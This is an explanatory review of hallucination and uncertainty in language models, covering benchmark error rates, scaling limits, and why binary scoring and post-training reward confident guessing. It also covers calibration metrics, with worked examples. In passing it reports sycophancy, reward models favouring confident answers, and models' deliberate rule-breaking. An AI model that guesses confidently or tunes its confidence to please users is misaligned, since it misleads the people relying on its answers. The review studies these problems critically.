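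The same model can therefore look reliable or unreliable depending on the measure. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12% of these questions, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier. But when Fable 5.2 does not produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The whole improvement came from a drop in the share of questions that the model fails to answer correctly, from 64% to 21%, even though the newer question set is harder. With the same accuracy but Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate of 26%, Fable 5.2 would have been wrong on only 5% or 6% of questions.

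A model's hallucination rate can rise without its judgement getting worse, because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and those change as it learns. Suppose a model answers 40 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 30 wrong and abstains from 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. With further training, it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and 10 of those it used to get wrong. It now answers 70 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains from 10. It makes a third fewer errors, but its hallucination rate has risen to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

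Extra reasoning before answering seems to make little difference to Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. At its three highest effort settings, its accuracy was 79%, 78% and 77% and its net scores were 67, 65 and 64, so its hallucination rate stayed between about 57% and 59%. Earlier models may have behaved differently. When Kirichenko and colleagues allowed models more reasoning before an answer, their accuracy rose but they became worse at abstaining.

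Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading closed models, so the rise in accuracy cannot be credited to scale alone. Better training text and methods may account for much of it.

### What a low hallucination rate can cost

A model evidently does not have to be large to avoid stating falsehoods. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, had the lowest hallucination rates in early December 2026, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, was third at 8%. Whatever its accuracy, a model with a hallucination rate of 8% gives wrong answers to at most 8% of all questions, so LFM3-1.7B made fewer errors in total than Fable 5.2.

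A low hallucination rate is not much of an achievement on its own, since a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. A small model that knows few of the answers can come close to that by declining nearly every question, and it loses few correct answers. Abstaining selectively is harder for a model that knows most of the answers, because it has to identify the minority of questions it would get wrong.

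Carbon's ranking implies that its medium setting answered at most about 65% of questions correctly, at least 14 percentage points below Fable 5.2. The third-highest net score is 64, and Carbon is not in the top three, so its net score is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%, because the model would be wrong on 4% of the 35% it did not answer correctly, or 1.4% of all questions.

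Over 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Carbon would give at most about 650 right answers and between 14 and 40 wrong ones. Fable 5.2 does better if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which is how the net score weights them. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon could do better, but only if its accuracy is close to the upper limit.

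Carbon's abstentions may not explain the gap in accuracy. They lowered its accuracy only if it would have answered some of those questions correctly, and that number could be large or zero. One way to check would be to give Carbon the same questions again without the option of abstaining and count how many of its earlier abstentions become correct answers. Accuracy alone understates how much a cautious model can recall, since it leaves out correct answers the model could have given but didn't.

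Such a test would separate how much a model knows from how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge, which the published scores mix together. The model's accuracy would show how much it knows if it had to answer every question. Recognising its limits requires the model to be less confident on the questions it would get wrong than on the ones it would get right. Developers can lower the hallucination rate just by making a model more reluctant to answer, so the rate does not directly measure either ability. A low rate is good evidence that a model recognises its limits only if the model also answers most of the questions it could get right.

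### The cost of reducing errors by scaling

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science at any affordable cost. They start from the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. These describe how the pretraining loss falls as a power of the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it:

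loss ∝ *N*^(−α)

Here *N* is the amount of the resource and α (alpha) is a small positive number. Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as a generous value for α. At that value, cutting the loss by a factor of ten would take 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times as much of the resource, and halving it would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much. For computing power the measured exponent is only 0.05, so a tenfold reduction would take 10^20 times as much. Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates quantities by random sampling, is notorious for converging slowly, but its exponent is 0.5, so a tenfold reduction in error takes only a hundred times the computation.

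Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are small. A network learns by transforming well-behaved inputs into outputs with "fat tails", in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. Errors with fat tails average out slowly, however much data the network sees. They present this mechanism as likely but don't prove it.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on treating loss as the rate of wrong answers. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the two are not equivalent. A model that gives "cat" too low a probability after "The dog chased" has a higher loss, but it has not stated anything false. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because real text is never fully predictable.

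The AA-Omniscience scores show how far actual error rates can diverge from the scaling law. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by a factor of about 2.6, even though the question set had become harder. If errors followed the scaling law with an exponent of 0.1, that drop would have required about 14,000 times the resources, and no developer's computing power grew nearly that much in a year. Some of the improvement probably came from better methods, which the scaling law holds fixed. Coveney and Succi leave reasoning models out of their analysis.

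Their conclusion may still hold for the standard they have in mind, because scientific work often needs error rates far below 12%, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove. But they use "uncertainty" to mean the size of a model's errors, like the error bar on a measurement, rather than the model's confidence in an answer. Their scaling argument therefore does not rule out a system that often lacks the answer but rarely misleads users. Such a system could make the answers it gives more reliable by withholding doubtful ones, even if its loss stayed the same.

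### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit that applies to models of any size. Some prompts do not contain enough information to determine the right answer. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as the fraction of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt can remove:

reliability ceiling = *I*(*X*; *Y*) ÷ *H*(*Y*)

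*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the correct output *Y* before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how many bits of information the prompt *X* gives about *Y*. Suppose the correct answer to a request for "the capital of this country" is equally likely to be any of 16 cities, so the entropy is 4 bits. If other details in the prompt narrow the choice to four cities, the prompt supplies 2 of the 4 bits, and the ceiling is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The success rate is lower than this fraction, because the best possible guess among the four cities would be right only 25% of the time.

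The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A model forms its output from the prompt, so the output cannot contain more information about the intended answer than the prompt did, however many parameters the model has.

Majumdar divides the gap between a task's highest achievable score and a perfect score of 1 into two parts. Extra context, such as a retrieved document or a clarification from the user, can close the resolvable part. The subjective part is permanent because the right output depends on taste or judgement. Proofs and arithmetic have neither part, and creative writing has a subjective part. Factual questions have only a resolvable part, so enough context could in principle raise their highest achievable score to 1.

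One of the revisions to the AA-Omniscience questions shows how context can remove ambiguity. An early draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases fit that description, so a model of any size could fail because of the wording. The revised question asked for the Privy Council case decided in 2020, which left only one answer.

The ceiling explains little of the remaining error on clear factual questions, because a question with exactly one correct answer determines that answer. The 21% that Fable 5.2 did not get right mostly reflects facts it had not learned or could not recall. Majumdar's account is less clear-cut here, because it treats missing world knowledge as context absent from the prompt. On either view, developers can close the gap by training the missing facts into the model or by using search to add them to the prompt.

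Majumdar also compared the best scores on existing benchmarks. On ambiguous question sets such as Natural Questions and QuAC, the leading models scored about the same, well below a perfect score, as one would expect near a ceiling. On simpler sets such as SimpleQA, scores were high and showed less sign of a plateau. This evidence is only suggestive, because errors in a benchmark's reference answers could produce the same pattern.

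The theorem limits how much of the intended answer a model can supply when the prompt is inadequate, but it does not imply that the model must hallucinate. The model can ask which country the user means, or say that it cannot tell, without stating anything false.

### Lower uncertainty is not better calibration

Some evidence appears more favourable to larger models. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models show lower uncertainty, which they took as a sign of better calibration. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) had found that measured uncertainty changes in a regular way as training data grows.

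Ou and colleagues tested models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval). They measured uncertainty in four ways and averaged the results over each dataset. One measure was semantic entropy, the spread of a model's repeated answers after grouping those with the same meaning. Larger models in the same family tended to be more accurate and to have lower average uncertainty.

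A larger model can know more and be less uncertain than a small one without its confidence being more trustworthy. Suppose a small model has an average confidence of 60% and is right 40% of the time, and a larger one has an average confidence of 90% and is right 60% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points for the small model and 30 for the larger one.

The table shows Ou and colleagues' direct measures of calibration and discrimination for semantic entropy in two pairs of models. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

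| Models and setting | Task | Calibration error, smaller → larger model | AUROC, smaller → larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 → 4 billion parameters, answer only | TriviaQA | 66 → 51 | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| | GSM8K | 92 → 84 | 0.46 → 0.51 |
| | HumanEval | 37 → 39 | 0.53 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 → 3 billion parameters, with reasoning | TriviaQA | 9 → 16 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| | GSM8K | 6 → 12 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
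| | HumanEval | 22 → 31 | 0.41 → 0.41 |

On the trivia questions, the larger model in each pair was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration improved with size for Qwen3 but worsened for Llama 3.2, whose calibration error rose on all three tasks. Some of the other differences are small compared with their margins of error, especially on HumanEval. Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers rather than the probability that an answer is correct, so part of the calibration error may come from converting it into a confidence score.

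Better discrimination is the more useful of the two improvements because poor calibration is easier to correct afterwards. Ou and colleagues also found that methods that ask a model to judge its own answers worked better in the larger models. But they tested only two sizes in each family, which is too few to establish a scaling law. None of the four models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the range is too small to predict how well confidence estimates work in the largest models.

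A model can also have low uncertainty when it is wrong. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varies, so it can't detect an error the model makes every time. A larger model that answers more consistently will have lower average uncertainty, even if some of that consistency comes from repeating its mistakes.

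## How scoring and post-training reward guessing

Most tests that developers use to compare language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Developers also use this rule as a training signal, which directly changes how confident a model becomes.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, and an abstention has no chance. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would earn about 10 points and lose no points for its roughly 3,640 errors. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the right answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. The proof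 doesn't depend on how the model works. It also covers models that can search the web, since guessing is still the best response when the search finds nothing useful.

Ranking models by accuracy can favour guessing over abstaining. When Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained from the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, although it made more than three times as many errors. Wei and colleagues intended SimpleQA to favour models that abstain when they are not confident, but developers often report only accuracy.

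Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of scoring is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing benchmarks. The other two each use a single benchmark. SWE-bench tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists ten benchmarks from these leaderboards, and nine of them give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem should get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, so a falsehood may still outscore an honest "I don't know".

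Kalai and colleagues examined only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. Some less prominent tests do favor admitting uncertainty over guessing. HELM's wider collection includes a test of social bias on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, and AA-Omniscience subtracts points for errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh the rest. They contrast guessing with starting every reply with "Certainly". One test can be enough to remove that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, but a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every major benchmark.

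The argument is weaker where it links leaderboards to model behaviour. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose training data, designs and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, which is plausible, but the survey does not measure it. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained from most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy as a result, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to guess.

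### Penalties and the threshold for answering

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does this, and the American SAT used to. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score = *p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only if

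*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

The table shows the threshold for four penalties, and the expected score for answers with three different chances of being right.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold | 60% likely to be right | 80% likely | 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule from 1970 in a different form. An examiner can produce the same thresholds without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

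Earlier hallucination tests mostly applied error penalties without stating them in the prompt. A model then can't adjust its answers to the penalty, so one that does well under a penalty of 9 will probably abstain too often to do well under a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring alongside each question, which they call an open rubric. The prompt gives the points lost for an error or earned for abstaining, or asks for a best guess if errors carry no penalty.

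One model can then do well under every penalty if it answers exactly the questions where its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence percentage.

The ranking of the two OpenAI models reversed when the prompt stated the scoring and asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's stayed at about 20%. The earlier ranking had reflected differences in how often the models guessed more than differences in their knowledge.

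### A safeguard that compares two answers

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether a change in scoring would give developers a reason to adopt a safeguard against hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, independently. The same model then receives the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer; otherwise, it returns "I don't know". The baseline is the average score of the same two answers without the check.

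The researchers ran this test once with the questions alone and again with the scoring stated, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. When the stated penalty was zero, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The table shows each average score first without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Not stated, *L* = 0 | Stated, *L* = 0 | Not stated, *L* = 1 | Stated, *L* = 1 |
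|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, for every model. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. A penalty of 1 lowers the score by the share of wrong answers, so the gap between the two "not stated" columns is the error rate, which fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 10 fewer correct answers and about 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones.

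When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero. The gains at zero penalty were small and came from choosing between two answers, since abstaining can't raise accuracy. They show that a system given the scoring rule doesn't need to abstain when abstaining can't help, so a developer can adopt the safeguard without losing accuracy.

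With a penalty of 1, the safeguard helped even when the prompt didn't describe the scoring. The benefit of stating the penalty is clearer in the scores without the safeguard, where Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. Both models could evidently withhold some of their doubtful answers when the prompt stated the penalty.

The models withheld too few answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the penalty, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues report that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Either the models' confidence was too high or they applied the instruction poorly, and the scores do not show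 which.

Kalai and colleagues ran the models in February 2026 with default settings on a single set of short factual questions. Newer models may respond better to stated penalties.

### What post-training does to calibration

The calibration curves in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report were an early sign that post-training can harm calibration. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many open models, whose base and post-trained versions they can download and compare.

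*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with their post-trained versions. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the four options. Average accuracy rose from 68% in the base models to 73% in the post-trained models in their usual chat format, but average calibration error also rose, from 6 to 22 percentage points.

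The chat format explains only a little of this. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prompted the post-trained models like base models, without the chat format, calibration error was still 19 points. Post-training raised calibration error from 6 to 11 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 6 to 42 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In all three families, the larger of the two models was better calibrated after post-training.

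*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that models write themselves, using open-ended trivia questions and taking the average probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence. Post-trained models were again worse calibrated than their base models in all three families tested. The developers of one family, Olmo 2, had released a version from each stage of post-training, and every method they had used harmed calibration.

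Tan and colleagues also gave the post-trained models' answers to the matching base models and used the base models' probabilities as confidence scores. On the trivia questions, this cut calibration error from 17 to 3 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 34 to 11 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rescaling the post-trained models' own scores with a single temperature, fitted on graded answers, worked about as well. Post-training therefore seems to have exaggerated these models' confidence without erasing the information in it. Base models are not reliably calibrated either. On SQuAD, a harder set of questions, their probabilities still gave calibration errors of 21 to 32 points.

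The effect occurs across languages and post-training recipes. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found overconfidence in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably did not contain. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found it in models tuned on different data. Post-training may also make answers depend more on how a question is worded. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 changed its answers more than the base version when researchers paraphrased the questions.

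### Why training raises confidence

For tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, developers often train a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the benchmark rule again, but now it adjusts the model's parameters. Take a group of questions on which a model can narrow the answer down to two candidates, the first of which is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the model gives the first candidate with probability *q*, then

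expected reward = 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The reward keeps rising until *q* reaches 1, so training pushes the model to give the first candidate every time. The model will still be right on only 60% of these questions, but it will assign that answer a probability near 1. Pretraining doesn't have this effect, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true proportions of 60% and 40%.

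*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes how, in practice, models trained on such rewards can put most of their probability on a single output, and how the rewards encourage them to guess when uncertain. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that these models become overconfident in their wrong answers. They also find that a training step that improves accuracy can conflict with one that improves calibration. Some researchers have responded with rewards that depend on the model's confidence as well as its correctness, as in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026).

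Training on human preferences raises confidence in a different way. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations published in 2025 for the resulting overconfidence. One is that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. The other is "preference collapse", in which the language model concentrates its probability on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, the model's tendency to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

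That paper attributes the damage to developers optimising what they measure and rarely measuring calibration. The case is strongest for right-or-wrong rewards, where experiments have found the overconfidence that the arithmetic predicts. It is less complete for preference training, because people would still prefer assured answers even if every leaderboard penalised errors. Post-training also helps factual accuracy by making models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as the preprint by Kalai and colleagues notes.

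### Limits of better incentives

People rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without stated scoring are closer to real use. Even a model that handles stated penalties perfectly needs a default for questions that state none, and no single default suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any positive penalty for wrong answers.

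A company that builds a medical or legal product could state a confidence threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. For general use, a model would have to infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues only prompted existing models, so their experiment doesn't show whether training on stated penalties would make a model more careful when the prompt doesn't include one.

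A more basic difficulty is that an incentive to abstain helps only if the model has some signal of which answers are doubtful. GPT-5-mini appears to have had one, because when the prompt asked for a best guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred than when it was given the questions alone, but only about 6 more correctly. So roughly 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being asked to guess. This comparison is approximate because the model generated new answers in the second run, but its abstentions were clearly far from random.

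The signal was also incomplete, since more than half of the answers the model gave freely were wrong. The four larger models' negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest a similar limit, although poor use of the instruction may partly explain them.

The two-answer safeguard helped because disagreement between a model's answers carried information that the model had not fully used when deciding whether to answer. Like semantic entropy, it cannot detect an error that the model repeats. Gemini 3 Pro still answered about 9% of the bare questions wrongly under the safeguard, and a heavier penalty would not show which of its matching answers were wrong.

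## What a good uncertainty estimate must do

Many researchers argue that people cannot rely on a language model without an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. Models will still make some errors however good they become, and people can act well on an answer only if they know its risk of error. A single error rate for the whole model is not enough, because the risk differs from one answer to the next.

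### The case for calibrated uncertainty

It seems safe to assume for now that models will keep making errors. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

Court cases show the harm of acting on AI answers without knowing how likely they are to be wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One sanctions order required attorneys to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

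An average error rate is not enough. Suppose an analyst asks a model for 40 figures and knows that it gets 10% of such figures wrong. About four are probably false, but the analyst has to check all 40 to find them. Suppose the model also gives a reliable confidence for each figure, and 30 of them have a 1% risk of error while the other ten have a 37% risk. The average is still 10%, but checking only the ten doubtful figures should catch 3.7 of the four expected errors.

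Hu and colleagues argue that trust requires reliability, that reliability depends on calibration, and that developers should therefore make calibration a main target of training and testing. In their view, a system could use its confidence internally to decide when to search, ask a question or pass the matter to a person, rather than attach a percentage to every answer. Yona and colleagues also want models to recognise their own uncertainty, but put more weight on discrimination than on calibration.

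The argument shows that somebody needs an estimate of each answer's risk, but not that the model has to supply it, since a separate checking system might do so. It also has little force where errors are rare enough to ignore, as with a pocket calculator, or too minor to matter.

### Better knowledge, retrieval and outside checking

The rival view is that developers should concentrate on preventing errors instead of estimating their likelihood. Recent progress partly supports this view. Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors on AA-Omniscience than the leader of a year earlier because it answers more questions correctly, although Gemini 4 Carbon owes much of its low error rate to declining questions. Some errors also escape any measure of the model's own uncertainty. Kang and colleagues give the example of how many goals Messi has scored this year. The right answer changes during the season,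 but the model's answer and confidence don't change after training. A current source would fix this error, even though a confidence score would not reveal it.

Hu and colleagues reply that retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt, leaves the model's own confidence as miscalibrated as before. A separate hallucination detector also needs calibrated judgement, so adding one moves the problem to the detector. They also doubt that progress will solve the problem, citing a 2025 study in which models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulated errors during generation at about the same rate. The study examined text generation in general, so it is weak evidence about confidence in short factual answers.

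Checking answers against outside sources can be less accurate than measuring uncertainty. Kang and colleagues compared 16 methods of spotting wrong answers, including one that checks answers against Google search results. On trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini, the search check had an AUROC of 0.78, while semantic entropy had 0.81 and asking the model how sure it was had 0.84. With a small Llama model, the search check scored only 0.67. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may use search results much better.

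Another objection is that people prefer direct answers and find hedging evasive. Hu and colleagues reply that product designers should decide how to present uncertainty, but need a meaningful confidence score first. This seems right. Giving a model more knowledge and measuring its uncertainty also seem complementary, because added knowledge doesn't flag the remaining errors, and a confidence score can't supply missing facts or catch errors made with high confidence.

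### Scoring ten answers

Researchers judge confidence estimates with several scores, which can give conflicting results. The table shows a hypothetical example of ten answers, six of them correct, in order of confidence.

| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

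**Expected calibration error** measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Since a single answer is simply right or wrong, one first sorts the answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

With two bins of five, the more confident answers have an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 80%. The less confident ones have an average confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 40%. The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 7.5 points. The result depends on the bins, and with ten bins of one answer each, the same scores have a calibration error of 35.5 points.

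**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

The right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total, while the wrong one at 85% adds 0.7225. The average over all ten answers is 0.179, and a lower average is better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true belief gives the best score on average. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.25 by reporting 90% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule. In the invented set, giving every answer 60% confidence would reduce the calibration error from 7.5 points to zero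 but worsen the Brier score from 0.179 to 0.24.

**The AUROC** depends only on the order of the scores. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19 ÷ 24, or 0.79. Halving every confidence score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

**The curve of error rate against share of questions answered** shows how much a user can lower the error rate, and how many answers they give up, by refusing the least confident ones. The table gives five points on the curve.

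| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers given | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 25% | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The two least confident answers are both wrong, so dropping them loses no right answers. After that, removing more wrong answers means losing right ones too. To remove the wrong answer at 85%, we would have to drop four of the six right answers, because they have lower confidence.

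Some papers summarize this curve with a **prediction–rejection ratio**, which is 0 for refusing answers at random and 1 for refusing every wrong answer before any right one. In the invented set, accuracy averaged over the ten possible cut-offs is 78%. It would be 60% with random refusals and 89% with perfect ones, so the ratio is (78 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or about 0.62.

### Why good calibration can be useless

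A method can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, a score derived from the models' attention patterns had an average calibration error of only 5 points, but its AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. The probability of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of 39 points but an AUROC of 0.84. The token probabilities were therefore the better choice for catching wrong answers, and they could be rescaled on a sample of graded answers to improve their calibration.

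Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and is right 95% of the time on geography and 65% of the time on law. It is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, but a lawyer who asks it legal questions will find it badly overconfident. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a good result on a benchmark does not guarantee a good result on the particular kinds of question that matter to a user.

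Yona and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect of weak discrimination. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 75% of them correct, and drew confidence scores for the correct and incorrect answers from two overlapping distributions, with correct answers tending to score higher. They chose the distributions to resemble published results for real models, then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect. Any difficulty in separating right answers from wrong ones therefore came from the overlap.

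These scores had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, the simulated model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss the utility tax. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

The 5% here is a share of all questions asked, not of the answers given. The table shows the difference for 100 questions.

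| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, the model declines most questions, and about one in eight of the answers it does give is still wrong. With the same two distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the correct ones. That figure is sensitive to the shape of the invented scores near the top of the scale, so it isn't a forecast for a real system, but it shows how quickly the loss of correct answers can grow as the permitted error rate falls.

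### Can models separate truth from error?

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that most AUROCs for realistic factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and the best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79. They conjecture that the scores are limited not only by the methods but also by the models, which may lack the information needed to separate all their true answers from their false ones.

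Yona and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that models may not represent truth internally. Probes that detect false statements in one kind of text often fail on another. Some false answers come with high internal confidence. In a 2025 experiment, training that taught models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking did not teach them to confess to hallucinations, which one would expect if nothing inside the model marks a hallucination as false. This evidence is also compatible with the opposing view, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge, that models do represent truth internally but researchers have not yet found a good way to read it.

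Scores can also exceed the range of 0.70 to 0.85. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the best method on trivia reached 0.86 with the small Llama model, and a method that uses several language models reached 0.93 on school mathematics with GPT-4o-mini. But no method exceeded 0.72 on biographies, whose many obscure details are more like the facts that models tend to get wrong. Most of these results also come from models at least two years old.

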